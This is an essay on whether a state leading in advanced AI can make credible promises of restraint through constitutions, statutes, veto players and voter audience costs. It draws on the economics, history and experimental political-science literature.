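# Domestic law and democratic institutions as guarantees of a state's promises on advanced AI

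## What does it mean for a state to bind itself?

Self-binding means deliberately limiting one's own later choices, as when a person gives a friend the car keys before a party. A state binds itself through a constitution, a statute, a treaty or an institution that outlasts the government of the day. Economists and political scientists have written about the practice since the 1950s, in settings from monetary policy to nuclear deterrence. A state that leads in advanced AI may promise not to use its lead to coerce or destroy other states (a promise of restraint). The question is whether the leader's own laws, courts, legislature and voters can give other states good reason to believe that promise.

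The usual example is the United States. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a future in which American AI outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country's does. At the extreme, this could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep that position. They think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, partly because the leader would have to bring the damage from a retaliatory strike below disastrous levels. But even an unsure rival may start to consider preventive war if it fears for its survival, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats the risk as significant, while Patell and Guest also cite analysts who think such a war unlikely.

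A believable promise of restraint would weaken the motive for that attack. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a rival might not rely on pledges like these. The first is that power changes. A consequence that restrains Washington today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The second is that intentions change, because elections replace the people who decide, and those who stay may want different things once domination becomes possible. A president's sincerity does little to solve either problem. The rival wants a credible commitment, which is a promise it can believe because the state that made it could not break it, would lose too much by breaking it, or could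 be stopped by someone else.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The classic treatment of this problem in economics is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which showed that a government with fixed goals and good information can still fail to carry out its own best plan. One of its examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it wants people to expect no dams or levees. But builders can see that once houses stand on the plain, the government's sensible choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Patents pose the same problem. A state wants inventors to expect protection, but once an invention exists, everyone else would gain from using it freely.

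Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time the government announces it but no longer best when the time comes to act. This can happen even if nobody's goals change, and people who foresee it respond in advance.

AI restraint fits the pattern closely. The leader benefits early, when rivals who believe its promise hold off from attacking. By the time it has to keep the promise by passing up gains it could easily take, it has already had that benefit.

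Kydland and Prescott wanted to replace discretion with rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and with institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The emergency exception does little harm when the rules cover tax rates, but between armed states it could defeat the rule. When a leading state most wants to escape its promise, it will often be able to claim plausibly that there is an emergency.

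### Ulysses and his crew

Writers on self-binding often return to Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2000), who studied the image at length, separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, lists protection from passion, preference change and time inconsistency among the reasons. The devices include removing an option, penalizing it, delaying it, or keeping oneself from learning that it exists.

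Elster once took fairly seriously the idea that a nation making a constitution binds itself while its head is clear, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. He later backed away from it, largely because his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objected that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks Seip overstated the point but came closer to the truth than those who see constitution-making as mainly self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by stopping the rowers' ears with wax. In a separate essay, Elster warns that treating a collectivity as one large individual can be very misleading.

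A US law on AI restraint would be one Congress limiting later presidents, or a party that expects to lose the next election limiting the winner, rather than the country binding itself. A foreign government might take some comfort from that, because people who bind their opponents have their own reasons to keep the limits in place, but it might also notice that those people can lose power.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Their captain ordered them to keep him tied to the mast, and the same captain is now shouting at them to untie him. In a state, the shipmates are officials, soldiers and judges, and many of them work for the person they are supposed to restrain.

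### Bargaining with a state that is about to grow stronger

A rival can distrust the leader's promise without suspecting the leader of bad intentions. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there should be some peaceful division of the stakes that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side will later gain by breaking the deal and no higher authority can stop it.

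In a hypothetical example, two states divide 100 units of something valuable in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything not yet divided. War costs the weakening state 10 units, once, and for simplicity costs the rising state nothing. The weakening state has a 50% chance of winning if it fights in the first period and 10% if it waits until the second.

Fighting now is worth 140 to the weakening state (half of 300, less 10). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole 100 today. After that, it can count only on what its threat to fight will bring, which by then is just 10 (a tenth of the remaining 200, less 10). Peace is therefore worth at most 110, so the weakening state attacks.

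| Outcome | Weakening state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 140 | 150 |
| Peace, with the rising state free to choose later | 110 at most | 190 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 40 later | 140 | 160 |

If the rising state could bind itself to hand over 40 in the second period, the weakening state would do equally well from peace or war, and with slightly more than 40 it would prefer peace. The rising state would be better off too, with 160 instead of 150. But when the second period arrives, it can offer 10 and keep 190, and both sides know this from the start.

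*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition, which is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, peace saves 10, while the rising state's expected payoff from war rises from 150 to 180. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the weakening state's chance of winning fell to 30% in the second period and did not reach 10% until the third. Its threat to fight would still be worth 50 in the second period, so peace could give it as much as 150, and it would have no reason to attack.

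Doubt about whether the shift is coming has a similar effect. A rival that sees only an even chance of its position collapsing expects 50 later on average, so it also prefers peace. Peace then depends less on the promise, which is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible under realistic uncertainty than in the worst case.

In Fearon's account, the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

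The hope behind domestic guarantees is that a rising state's own courts and legislature can provide the enforcement that the international system lacks. But Powell's article lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons why bargainers may be unable to commit, alongside anarchy and the absence of the rule of law.

### Backing a promise with costs

Promises are easy to make, so states try to back them with costly signals. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A hand-tying signal hurts the leader only if the leader breaks the promise. The standard example is a public pledge that would bring audience costs, the political damage from going back on one's word. A sunk-cost signal burdens the sender immediately, whatever the sender does later. The usual example is moving troops.

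Real actions tend to mix the two. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that mobilization costs money but also raises the chance of victory and puts reputations at stake. Quek adds two types. Installment costs fall due later no matter what the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs fall due now, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, every type improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low.

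Fearon was writing mainly about threats to fight, and he found that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs. The case against sunk costs looks even stronger for promises of restraint. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from reaching dominance without a war, so it would willingly bear the same cost to look harmless. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to making such promises credible. The same reasoning applies to a president who may work for years and use up a great deal of political capital to get a restraint law through Congress. That effort is mostly a sunk cost, and the rival should care more about the consequences a later president would face for breaking the law.

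Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have mostly avoided binding themselves, both during the Cold War and since, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. That argument concerns promises to fight, and states may find it easier to promise not to attack. Still, a government that dislikes losing flexibility will probably also ask for exceptions in a law that commits it to restraint on AI.

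### The legal forms a promise can take

In the United States, the same promise could take several legal forms, which differ in who must agree to it and who can undo it.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose it; three-quarters of the states ratify it | The same bodies, by another amendment; courts can also narrow its meaning |
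| Statute | Majorities in both houses plus the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | A later Congress, by the same procedure; courts, if they find it unconstitutional |
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president alone; a later statute can also override its effect at home |
| Executive agreement | The president, with authority from Congress or on the president's own powers | Usually the president or a successor, though a statute behind it stays in force until Congress repeals it |
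| Executive policy | The president or a department | The same office, at any time |

A treaty creates a duty toward other states under international law, while a statute binds officials at home but may give a foreign government no legal claim if they break it. A state often needs both. In the United States, for example, many international agreements take effect domestically only once Congress passes a law to implement them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018).

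The United States now makes few of its international agreements as treaties. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, and treaties have become rarer since. An American commitment on AI would therefore probably take a form that doesn't require approval by two-thirds of the Senate, unless someone made a deliberate effort to use a treaty.

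### What domestic institutions could change

In the numerical example, the rising state gains 30 by breaking its promise, because it keeps 190 instead of 160. Domestic institutions could interfere with that choice in four ways.

The most direct way for a state to bind itself is to give another body a veto. If the president needs the legislature's approval before using AI against another country, the legislature becomes a veto player, a body whose agreement the action requires. This protects the other country only if the legislature would refuse, and it might not, because its members' voters may share in the gains.

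Punishment instead changes the leader's incentives. Voters, party colleagues or prosecutors might penalize a leader for a breach by more than the leader gains from it. Because the gain goes to the country while the penalty falls on one person or party, a penalty much smaller than the national gain can still deter. Punishment can fail completely if the public is pleased with the result of the breach.

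An independent enforcer, such as a court, would order the state to keep its promise whether or not doing so still benefits the state. Judges whom the president cannot dismiss are better placed to do this than officials whom the president can dismiss, but the judges still rely on those officials to carry out the order.

The last route is information, because a veto or a court order reassures a foreign government only if that government can see it working. Public statutes, open hearings and published judgments all help. American law requires some openness about international agreements. Brookings' *Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) describes rules that require the State Department to send Congress each agreement with a precise citation of its legal authority, and the executive branch to publish a yearly compilation. The same rules let the president send an agreement to the foreign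 affairs committees under an injunction of secrecy if disclosure would harm national security. A rival government outside the deal would then not know what the president had agreed to, even though members of Congress would.

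## How could a constitution or a legislature make a promise believable?

In 1617 James I of England borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, compare this record with what followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gave James II's throne to William and Mary and rewrote the terms of their rule. Their article is the classic argument that domestic institutions can make a ruler's promise believable.

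Reputation gives a king who expects to borrow again some reason to repay. North and Weingast think it fails in wartime, because a ruler whose survival is at stake cares much less about future loans than about keeping the money now. The dominant AI state that Patell and Guest describe might also stop caring about its reputation, but because it felt safe.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. The Crown could no longer get around Parliament by legislating by proclamation, living on independent revenue or dismissing judges who ruled against it. Parliament began to set aside a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the Bank of England, a private company, handled the government's loan accounts, which made it hard for the government to draw on a new loan while defaulting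 on an old one.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest rate fell from 14% on the government's first long-term loans in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast accept that economic conditions explain some of the growth in debt, but not how sudden or large it was. Lenders must have come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

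This history should only partly reassure a foreign government. Much of the borrowed money paid for a war against France, and North and Weingast say that England's new ability to borrow played a critical role in defeating it. Parliament protected the lenders because their interests were represented there, while those of the French were not. A promise of AI restraint has to reassure foreigners who, like the French, have no representation in the legislature of the state making it.

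### Whose interests hold the veto

Even the lenders were less secure than the falling interest rates suggest. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees that adding veto points (places where someone can block a change) improves credibility on average, but argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Most members of Parliament after 1688 were landowners, who kept paying even though a default could have lowered their land taxes. Financiers held only 10–15% of the seats in the House of Commons.

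Stasavage's answer is party politics. The financiers belonged to the Whig party, whose landowning members supported the Bank and the taxes that serviced the debt in exchange for the financiers' votes on other matters, including religious toleration, a Protestant succession and war with France. When the Whigs held the Commons between 1708 and 1710, they even raised the tax on land. Party leaders could enforce the bargain by influencing who stood for election, and more than 85% of members of the Commons never voted across party lines.

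The Whigs lost power in 1710, when Queen Anne appointed a ministry of Tories, the party more hostile to the government's debt and the Bank of England. The Tories won a landslide in the Commons that October. The Bank's stock fell 20% between July and the beginning of November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it forced its creditors to exchange short-term navy debt for shares in the new South Sea Company. The Whigs still had a majority in the House of Lords, but the queen ended it in 1712 by creating 12 new Tory peers.

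The constitution of 1688 was in force throughout. Interest rates fell again once the Whigs controlled both houses in 1715, although the end of the war helped. Using loans from 1690 to 1730, Stasavage estimates that rates differed by about two percentage points between full Whig and full Tory control, after allowing for inflation and the amount borrowed. He has few observations, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the events of 1710. He also describes a French proposal of 1715 to establish limited government in order to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

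A legislature protects outsiders only when enough of its members want to. A rival government assessing an American AI law would need to know which groups in Congress would lose from a breach, and whether they belonged to a coalition strong enough to block it. These groups needn't be large, since the financiers were a small minority but had something to trade. The rival would also have reason to reconsider its assessment after every election, as holders of Bank stock did in 1710.

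### Why three vetoes may be worth no more than one

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of veto players. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. In the European Union, for example, until 1987 every government in practice had a veto in the Council of Ministers, where member governments vote on laws. The members then moved to qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, credits the change with hundreds of new pieces of legislation and a single market within five years.

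But counting veto players can be misleading if they tend to agree. Suppose a president needs three bodies to consent before breaking a promise, and each would consent half the time. The chance that all three consent depends heavily on whether they decide independently:

| How the three bodies decide | Chance that all three consent |
|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% |
| Together in half of cases, independently in the rest | 31.25% |
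| Always together, because one party controls them | 50% |

Adding a fourth independent body would cut the first figure to 6.25%, but adding one controlled by the same party would leave the last figure at 50%.

Tsebelis has a similar rule for counting veto players, which he calls absorption. A body whose views lie between those of the other veto players isn't counted, because it will accept any change that they all accept. If parties were perfectly disciplined, one party holding the House, the Senate and the presidency would count as a single veto player. Tsebelis thinks American parties are less disciplined than that, so for 1993–94, when the Democrats held all three, he counts three veto players with similar but not identical views. He quotes James Madison, who made much the same point in *Federalist* No. 62 when he argued that two chambers make "sinister combinations" less likely the more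 they differ.

Even 12.5% may be too high for a promise that has to last. If that were the chance every year, independently, the chance of all three bodies consenting in the same year at least once in ten years would be about 74%. Real legislatures don't reconsider at random each year, so this probably overstates the danger. Still, a rival that could be permanently dominated after one breach has to worry about the highest risk in any year rather than the average risk.

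A government may also be able to avoid the veto altogether. When President Mitterrand of France faced a hostile right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances (decrees with the force of law). The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary bills, which, as Tsebelis points out, he couldn't veto. A government could similarly get around an AI law that required consent for military operations but not for covert ones.

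### Consent before the act, or reversal after it

The most important complication is that veto players protect the status quo. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players tends to keep deficits high in a country used to high deficits, like Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, like Switzerland. Their effect on a promise of restraint therefore depends on what happens when they disagree.

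The reversion point is Stasavage's term for what happens when politicians can't agree. If they can't agree on a new tax rate, the old one stays in force. But if revenue suddenly falls and they can't agree to raise taxes or cut spending, the government defaults. In that case, an extra veto player can make the government more likely to break its promise.

The United States could write a law on the coercive use of AI in either of two ways. It could require Congress to consent before the president acts, or it could let the president act and leave Congress to pass a law stopping it. The president could veto that law, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override. If every member votes, the numbers are as follows:

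| | Congress must consent first | The president may act until Congress stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Support the president needs | A majority in both chambers | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| Support opponents need | Enough votes to deny a majority in one chamber | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Result if the chambers disagree | The president may not act | The president may continue |

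If 60 senators oppose using an AI system against another country, they can prevent it on their own under the first rule. Under the second, they cannot prevent it even if every member of the House agrees with them. Congress is therefore a strong guarantee under the first rule and a very weak one under the second, even though its members' opinions are the same.

Even a successful override might come too late to help the victim. If a president used AI to disable another country's nuclear forces, a later vote could not restore the position that country had been in.

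Under the English settlement, the king needed Parliament's consent first, though North and Weingast stress that this still allowed action in a crisis. Parliament also controlled new taxes, so a king who wanted to fight an expensive war had to keep coming back for money. Congress has a similar power over spending, and here disagreement can favor restraint, because the executive may not get the funds it wants. But this power gives Congress less control over an AI system that the government has already built and can run cheaply.

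### What approval by a legislature can show

A legislature can also help when a state first makes its promise. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate for a treaty, while an executive agreement is easier to make. Martin (2003) argues in *The President and International Commitments* that choosing the harder route signals that the president intends to comply. She therefore expects presidents to use treaties for agreements with especially large benefits. In her earlier book, *Democratic Commitments* (2000), she argues more broadly that involving legislatures makes international commitments more credible.

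With AI restraint, a rival should learn little from the effort itself, which is mostly a sunk cost, but the vote seems more informative. Two-thirds of the Senate will usually include members of both parties, so the rival learns that the promise has some support among the president's opponents, one of whom may be the next president. A long debate can also reveal which exceptions senators want, and if the vote failed, the rival would know not to rely on the promise at all.

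But a promise can be hard to make and still easy to leave. *Samsons or Methuselahs*, an essay on the durability of treaties, discusses Martin's view alongside the argument that presidents can more easily withdraw from treaties on their own. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) adds that a president's withdrawal ends a treaty's direct effect in domestic law, while legislation behind an agreement stays in force. For AI restraint, a statute that requires consent before the act may therefore be worth more than a grander promise that one person can end.

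Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) makes the most general argument for relying on democracies' promises. Lipson thinks constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", meaning they can make more dependable bargains with one another than other states can. The chapter *Why Democratic Bargains Are Reliable* attributes this advantage to constitutions, open politics and the electorate, and the next chapter adds orderly leadership succession. Open debate lets foreigners see opposition to an agreement early, and constitutional procedures show them who has authority to make it. When a new leader takes office by established rules, the state's existing obligations normally carry over.

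This claim is about how well democracies bargain, and the statistical evidence for it is a separate matter. The mechanisms apply unevenly to AI. Lipson writes mainly about bargains among democracies, while an AI leader may most need to reassure an authoritarian rival. That rival could still read American statutes and watch Congress debate them, but it would learn much less about a classified AI program, where openness would be most useful. Orderly succession also has a drawback, because everyone knows in advance when a leader who opposes the promise could take over.

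### Who enforces the limits?

All these mechanisms assume that the rules have some force. Madison doubted this in *Federalist* No. 48 and warned against relying on "parchment barriers" to restrain an ambitious branch of government. The Statute of Monopolies was one such barrier in Stuart England. Parliament passed it in 1624 to stop the Crown from selling monopolies over existing trades, but, as North and Weingast show, the Crown evaded it for as long as it could manage without Parliament's money. The Crown also dismissed chief justices who ruled against it.

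North and Weingast say that the limits held better after 1688 because they had become self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties had their own reasons to respect them. Parliamentary forces had already overthrown Charles I and James II, so a new king had to take the threat of removal seriously. The king also gained from cooperating, because Parliament supplied enough tax revenue for the war he wanted to fight.

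Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each of two groups would lose 3 units if a president breached the constitution, and that a group loses 1 unit by resisting. If both groups resist, the president backs down and each loses only 1. If one resists alone, it fails and loses both amounts, a total of 4. Each group will therefore resist only if it expects the other to join in. A clear constitutional rule helps because both groups can recognize the same act as a breach.

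If a state broke a promise of AI restraint, the direct victims would be abroad. In the example, each group of citizens would lose 1 by resisting and nothing by staying quiet, and some might gain from the breach. The model therefore gives citizens no material reason to resist, though they might do so on principle. A perfectly clear rule wouldn't solve this, because the problem is no longer coordination.

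The best response I can see is to give people at home a stake in the foreign promise. Citizens may fear that a president who can use AI to coerce other countries without consent will later use it against them. If each group thinks there is an even chance of losing 3 units that way, its expected loss is 1.5 units, so giving up 1 unit to resist jointly makes sense again. A law that applied the same consent requirement to foreign and domestic coercion could make that connection easier to see. But a president's obvious reply would be to promise each group that only foreigners will suffer.

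## Would voters punish a leader who broke a promise of AI restraint?

Voters might punish a president for breaking a promise even if the breach hurts nobody at home. They may dislike a leader who can't be trusted, or worry that other countries will stop believing the United States. A leader who expects this punishment, known as an audience cost, has a reason to keep the promise, and a foreign government has a reason to rely on it. But most of the research is about threats to fight. The few studies of promises not to fight suggest that voters punish leaders less for breaking these promises than for backing down from threats, and one found that they don't punish them at all.

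### How a public commitment ties a leader's hands

The theory of audience costs comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

Suppose a leader would lose 20 units by fighting and 8 by giving up whatever is in dispute. After a public threat, each day of confrontation adds 3 units to the loss from backing down. On the fourth day that loss reaches 20, the same as from fighting, and from the fifth day the leader would rather fight. A leader who would lose 50 units by fighting wouldn't reach that point until after the fourteenth day, and so has good reason to back down early, while the loss is still small. The longer a leader holds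 out, the more likely it is that the leader really would fight, and the opponent can see this.

If the audience added 6 units a day instead of 3, the first leader would prefer war after only two days. Fearon and others therefore expected democracies to signal their intentions better. Because voters can remove a leader at the next election, democratic leaders should become committed sooner and more visibly.

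A promise of AI restraint may stand for years without a confrontation that the public follows, and nothing makes the political penalty for breaking it grow from day to day. A president could increase the penalty by repeating the promise in speeches and campaigns, but only if the president wanted to.

In the 1994 model, audience costs help because each side is unsure whether the other would fight. But Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, point out that some conflicts arise mainly from commitment problems instead, and that the theory doesn't predict that audience costs will matter in those conflicts. A rival's fear of a future American advantage is a commitment problem, so audience costs would help only if the penalty were large enough to change what a later president wants to do.

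### What voters dislike about an empty threat

Michael Tomz ran the first well-known experiment on the question in 2007. Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The empty threat cut approval by 16 percentage points. The most common reason people gave for disapproving, cited by 72%, was that the president had said one thing and done another.

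Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that voters punish presidents less for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. A pledge to use AI "responsibly" would therefore give voters very little to hold a president to. Trager and Vavreck also found that party cues affect how people judge presidents.

Leaders can also avoid the penalty for backing down by giving an excuse. In a scenario tested by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), the president backed down after citing new information. Approval was 39%, compared with 33% for a president who had never got involved. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the penalty had clearly disappeared.

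The standard comparison is also flawed because it combines two things people may dislike about a president's empty threat, threatening force and then failing to follow through. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two and found that people punish belligerence differently from inconsistency, and that the balance depends on who the leader's supporters are. Older experiments may therefore have overestimated how much people care about consistency. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) likewise criticizes the usual baseline as biased toward finding audience costs.

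A president who broke a promise of restraint would be using force or coercion as well as going back on a commitment, so people who dislike either would have grounds to object. Breaking the promise might therefore lose a president more support than making an empty threat would, but only among voters who already dislike coercion.

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) tested how Americans react when a trade policy violates an international agreement. People without firm views on trade disapproved of the violation, but people with strong views mostly judged the policy itself. This is a reason for caution about the other studies. If Americans came to hold strong views about using AI against a rival, a leader's earlier promise of restraint might change few minds.

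### Going in after promising to stay out

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) is the closest test of whether voters punish a broken promise of restraint. It opens with Abraham Lincoln, who said in March 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states but sent an army into Virginia that July. If voters value consistency, they should punish a leader for "backing in" to a conflict after promising to stay out, as well as for "backing out" of a threat.

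The researchers recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Everyone read about one country invading another. The president either threatened to send troops or said the United States would stay out, and then either sent them or didn't. Some people also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed. The sample was younger and better educated than Americans overall, but results were similar across subgroups.

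| What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|
| Said the US would stay out, and stayed out | 51% | |
| Said the US would stay out, then sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops, and sent them | 53% | |
| Threatened to send troops, then didn't | 29% | 65% |

To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Support was 22 points lower for a president who threatened to enter a conflict and then stayed out than for one who had stayed out all along. It was 12 points lower (with an interval of 4 to 19) for a president who promised to stay out and then went in than for one who had planned to go in from the start.

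A president who has already promised restraint faces a slightly different choice, shown in the first two rows of the table. Breaking the promise lowers approval from 51% to 41%. If the president cites new information, approval is 51% whether the promise is kept or broken.

That result makes a promise of AI restraint less credible, because a president who breaks it will almost certainly claim to have learned something new. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues separately tested the two parts of the excuse, new intelligence and agreement among military experts. Both reduced the penalty, new intelligence by slightly more. Intelligence is also easier for a president to invoke, since the public usually can't check it. Even people who had read nothing about new information were 8 percentage points more likely to assume the president had some when the president went in than when the president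 backed out.

The wording may explain some of the gap between 22 and 12. People could have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", so going in later wasn't clearly a breach. A promise that described the forbidden acts precisely might bring a larger penalty, but Levy and colleagues left that for later work.

The penalty may not exist. Takei and Paolino (2023), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found that people punish a president for backing out, but people didn't support a president who backed in any less than one who behaved consistently. A separate experiment by Quek in 2017, however, found that people punish leaders for breaking a commitment to peace. Together, these results suggest that voters sometimes impose a modest penalty, which may depend on the period and the conflict they have in mind.

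### Do other countries believe assurances?

Assurances can matter a great deal. President Kennedy's public pledge not to invade Cuba helped settle the missile crisis in 1962. But strong states have particular trouble making their assurances believable. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The more credible a state's threats are, the less credible its assurance that it won't punish a country that complies.

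Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested a version of this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. In their scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and says it wants peaceful relations afterwards. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

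People then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region even if Washington gave in. On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority lowered confidence in the assurance by about 0.2 points, while a record of restraint raised it by about 0.35. Superiority also made China's threat about 0.4 points more believable, but a record of restraint had no clear effect on how believable the threat was.

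So a good record more than made up for superior power, and there was no sign that it worked less well for a stronger China. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI leader, but the experiment concerned regional superiority over a country that would remain a great power. It didn't test an advantage that could leave the other side unable to respond.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, also notes that when the earlier study gave China a bad record, it described China as behaving more aggressively too, so people may have been reacting to the aggression instead of the broken deal. Takei kept the behavior the same for all participants. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan was planning a massive military buildup in the 2030s, and half were also told that this could count as violating the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

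For China, that information cut the share of people likely to believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the 5-point fall was not statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale showed a small drop. Takei had expected this difference because people tend to excuse an ally's behavior and see a rival's as a sign of its character.

This is damage to a country's reputation abroad, so it doesn't show that Chinese or Japanese voters would punish their own leaders. The pattern also suggests that America's allies might forgive a broken promise to China fairly easily, though Washington would probably mind their disapproval most. The lost credibility also had limited effects in the experiment, since people were about as willing as before to work with the government that had broken its commitment.

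Audience costs can reassure a rival only if the rival also expects American voters to impose them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatens a US military base and then does nothing. Respondents expected that leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if the leader had never made a threat. They expected a similar fall in a democracy (27 points) and a dictatorship (30 points), and found the two countries' threats about equally believable. Outsiders apparently expect leaders to lose support for breaking their word, but don't consider democracies more credible as a result. It is much less certain that officials in Beijing would reason the same way about an American promise.

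### Why historians find so few cases

Historians who look for audience costs in real crises mostly fail to find them. In *Audience Costs*, Trachtenberg (2012) examined a series of great-power confrontations and found little sign that leaders used public commitments to make retreat impossible. In 1911, for example, the British minister David Lloyd George warned Germany in a speech at the Mansion House in London. Trachtenberg thinks the speech strongly affected the outcome because it showed that Britain was willing to fight, not because it trapped the government politically.

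Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reached a similar conclusion about crises since 1945 in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). They argue that leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than whether it matches what the leader said. Fearon used Kennedy's televised speech on Cuba as an example, but Takei and colleagues point out that both historical studies doubt that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid much attention to the domestic pressure on Kennedy.

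Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) challenged the statistical evidence. They argued that the usual datasets include many disputes in which nobody made a real coercive threat. When they looked only at actual threats, those made by democracies were no more successful than others.

Kenneth Schultz (2001) gave the standard reply, which is that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will rarely make threats they don't intend to carry out. The penalty then hardly ever appears in the historical record, even though fear of it shapes what leaders do. The same could be true of restraint, since a president who expected voters to be furious about a breach would keep the promise, and historians would find no punishment.

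I think this reply explains how the theory could hold despite the missing cases, but it gives a rival little reason to rely on the promise. We would expect an empty record if the penalty were enormous, but also if there were no penalty and leaders had no reason to break their promises. The experiments matter so much because researchers can make the president break the promise and measure the response. Their estimates of the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint range from zero to about 12 points.

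### From a survey answer to a lost election

Survey respondents all read what the president promised and did, but a real AI operation might be secret, or might look like an accident or the work of criminals. The target would have good reason to complain publicly, but many Americans would distrust an accusation from a rival government. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum 2010) connects audience costs to whether an independent press can inform the public. A classified cyberattack would be much harder for reporters to cover than a troop deployment.

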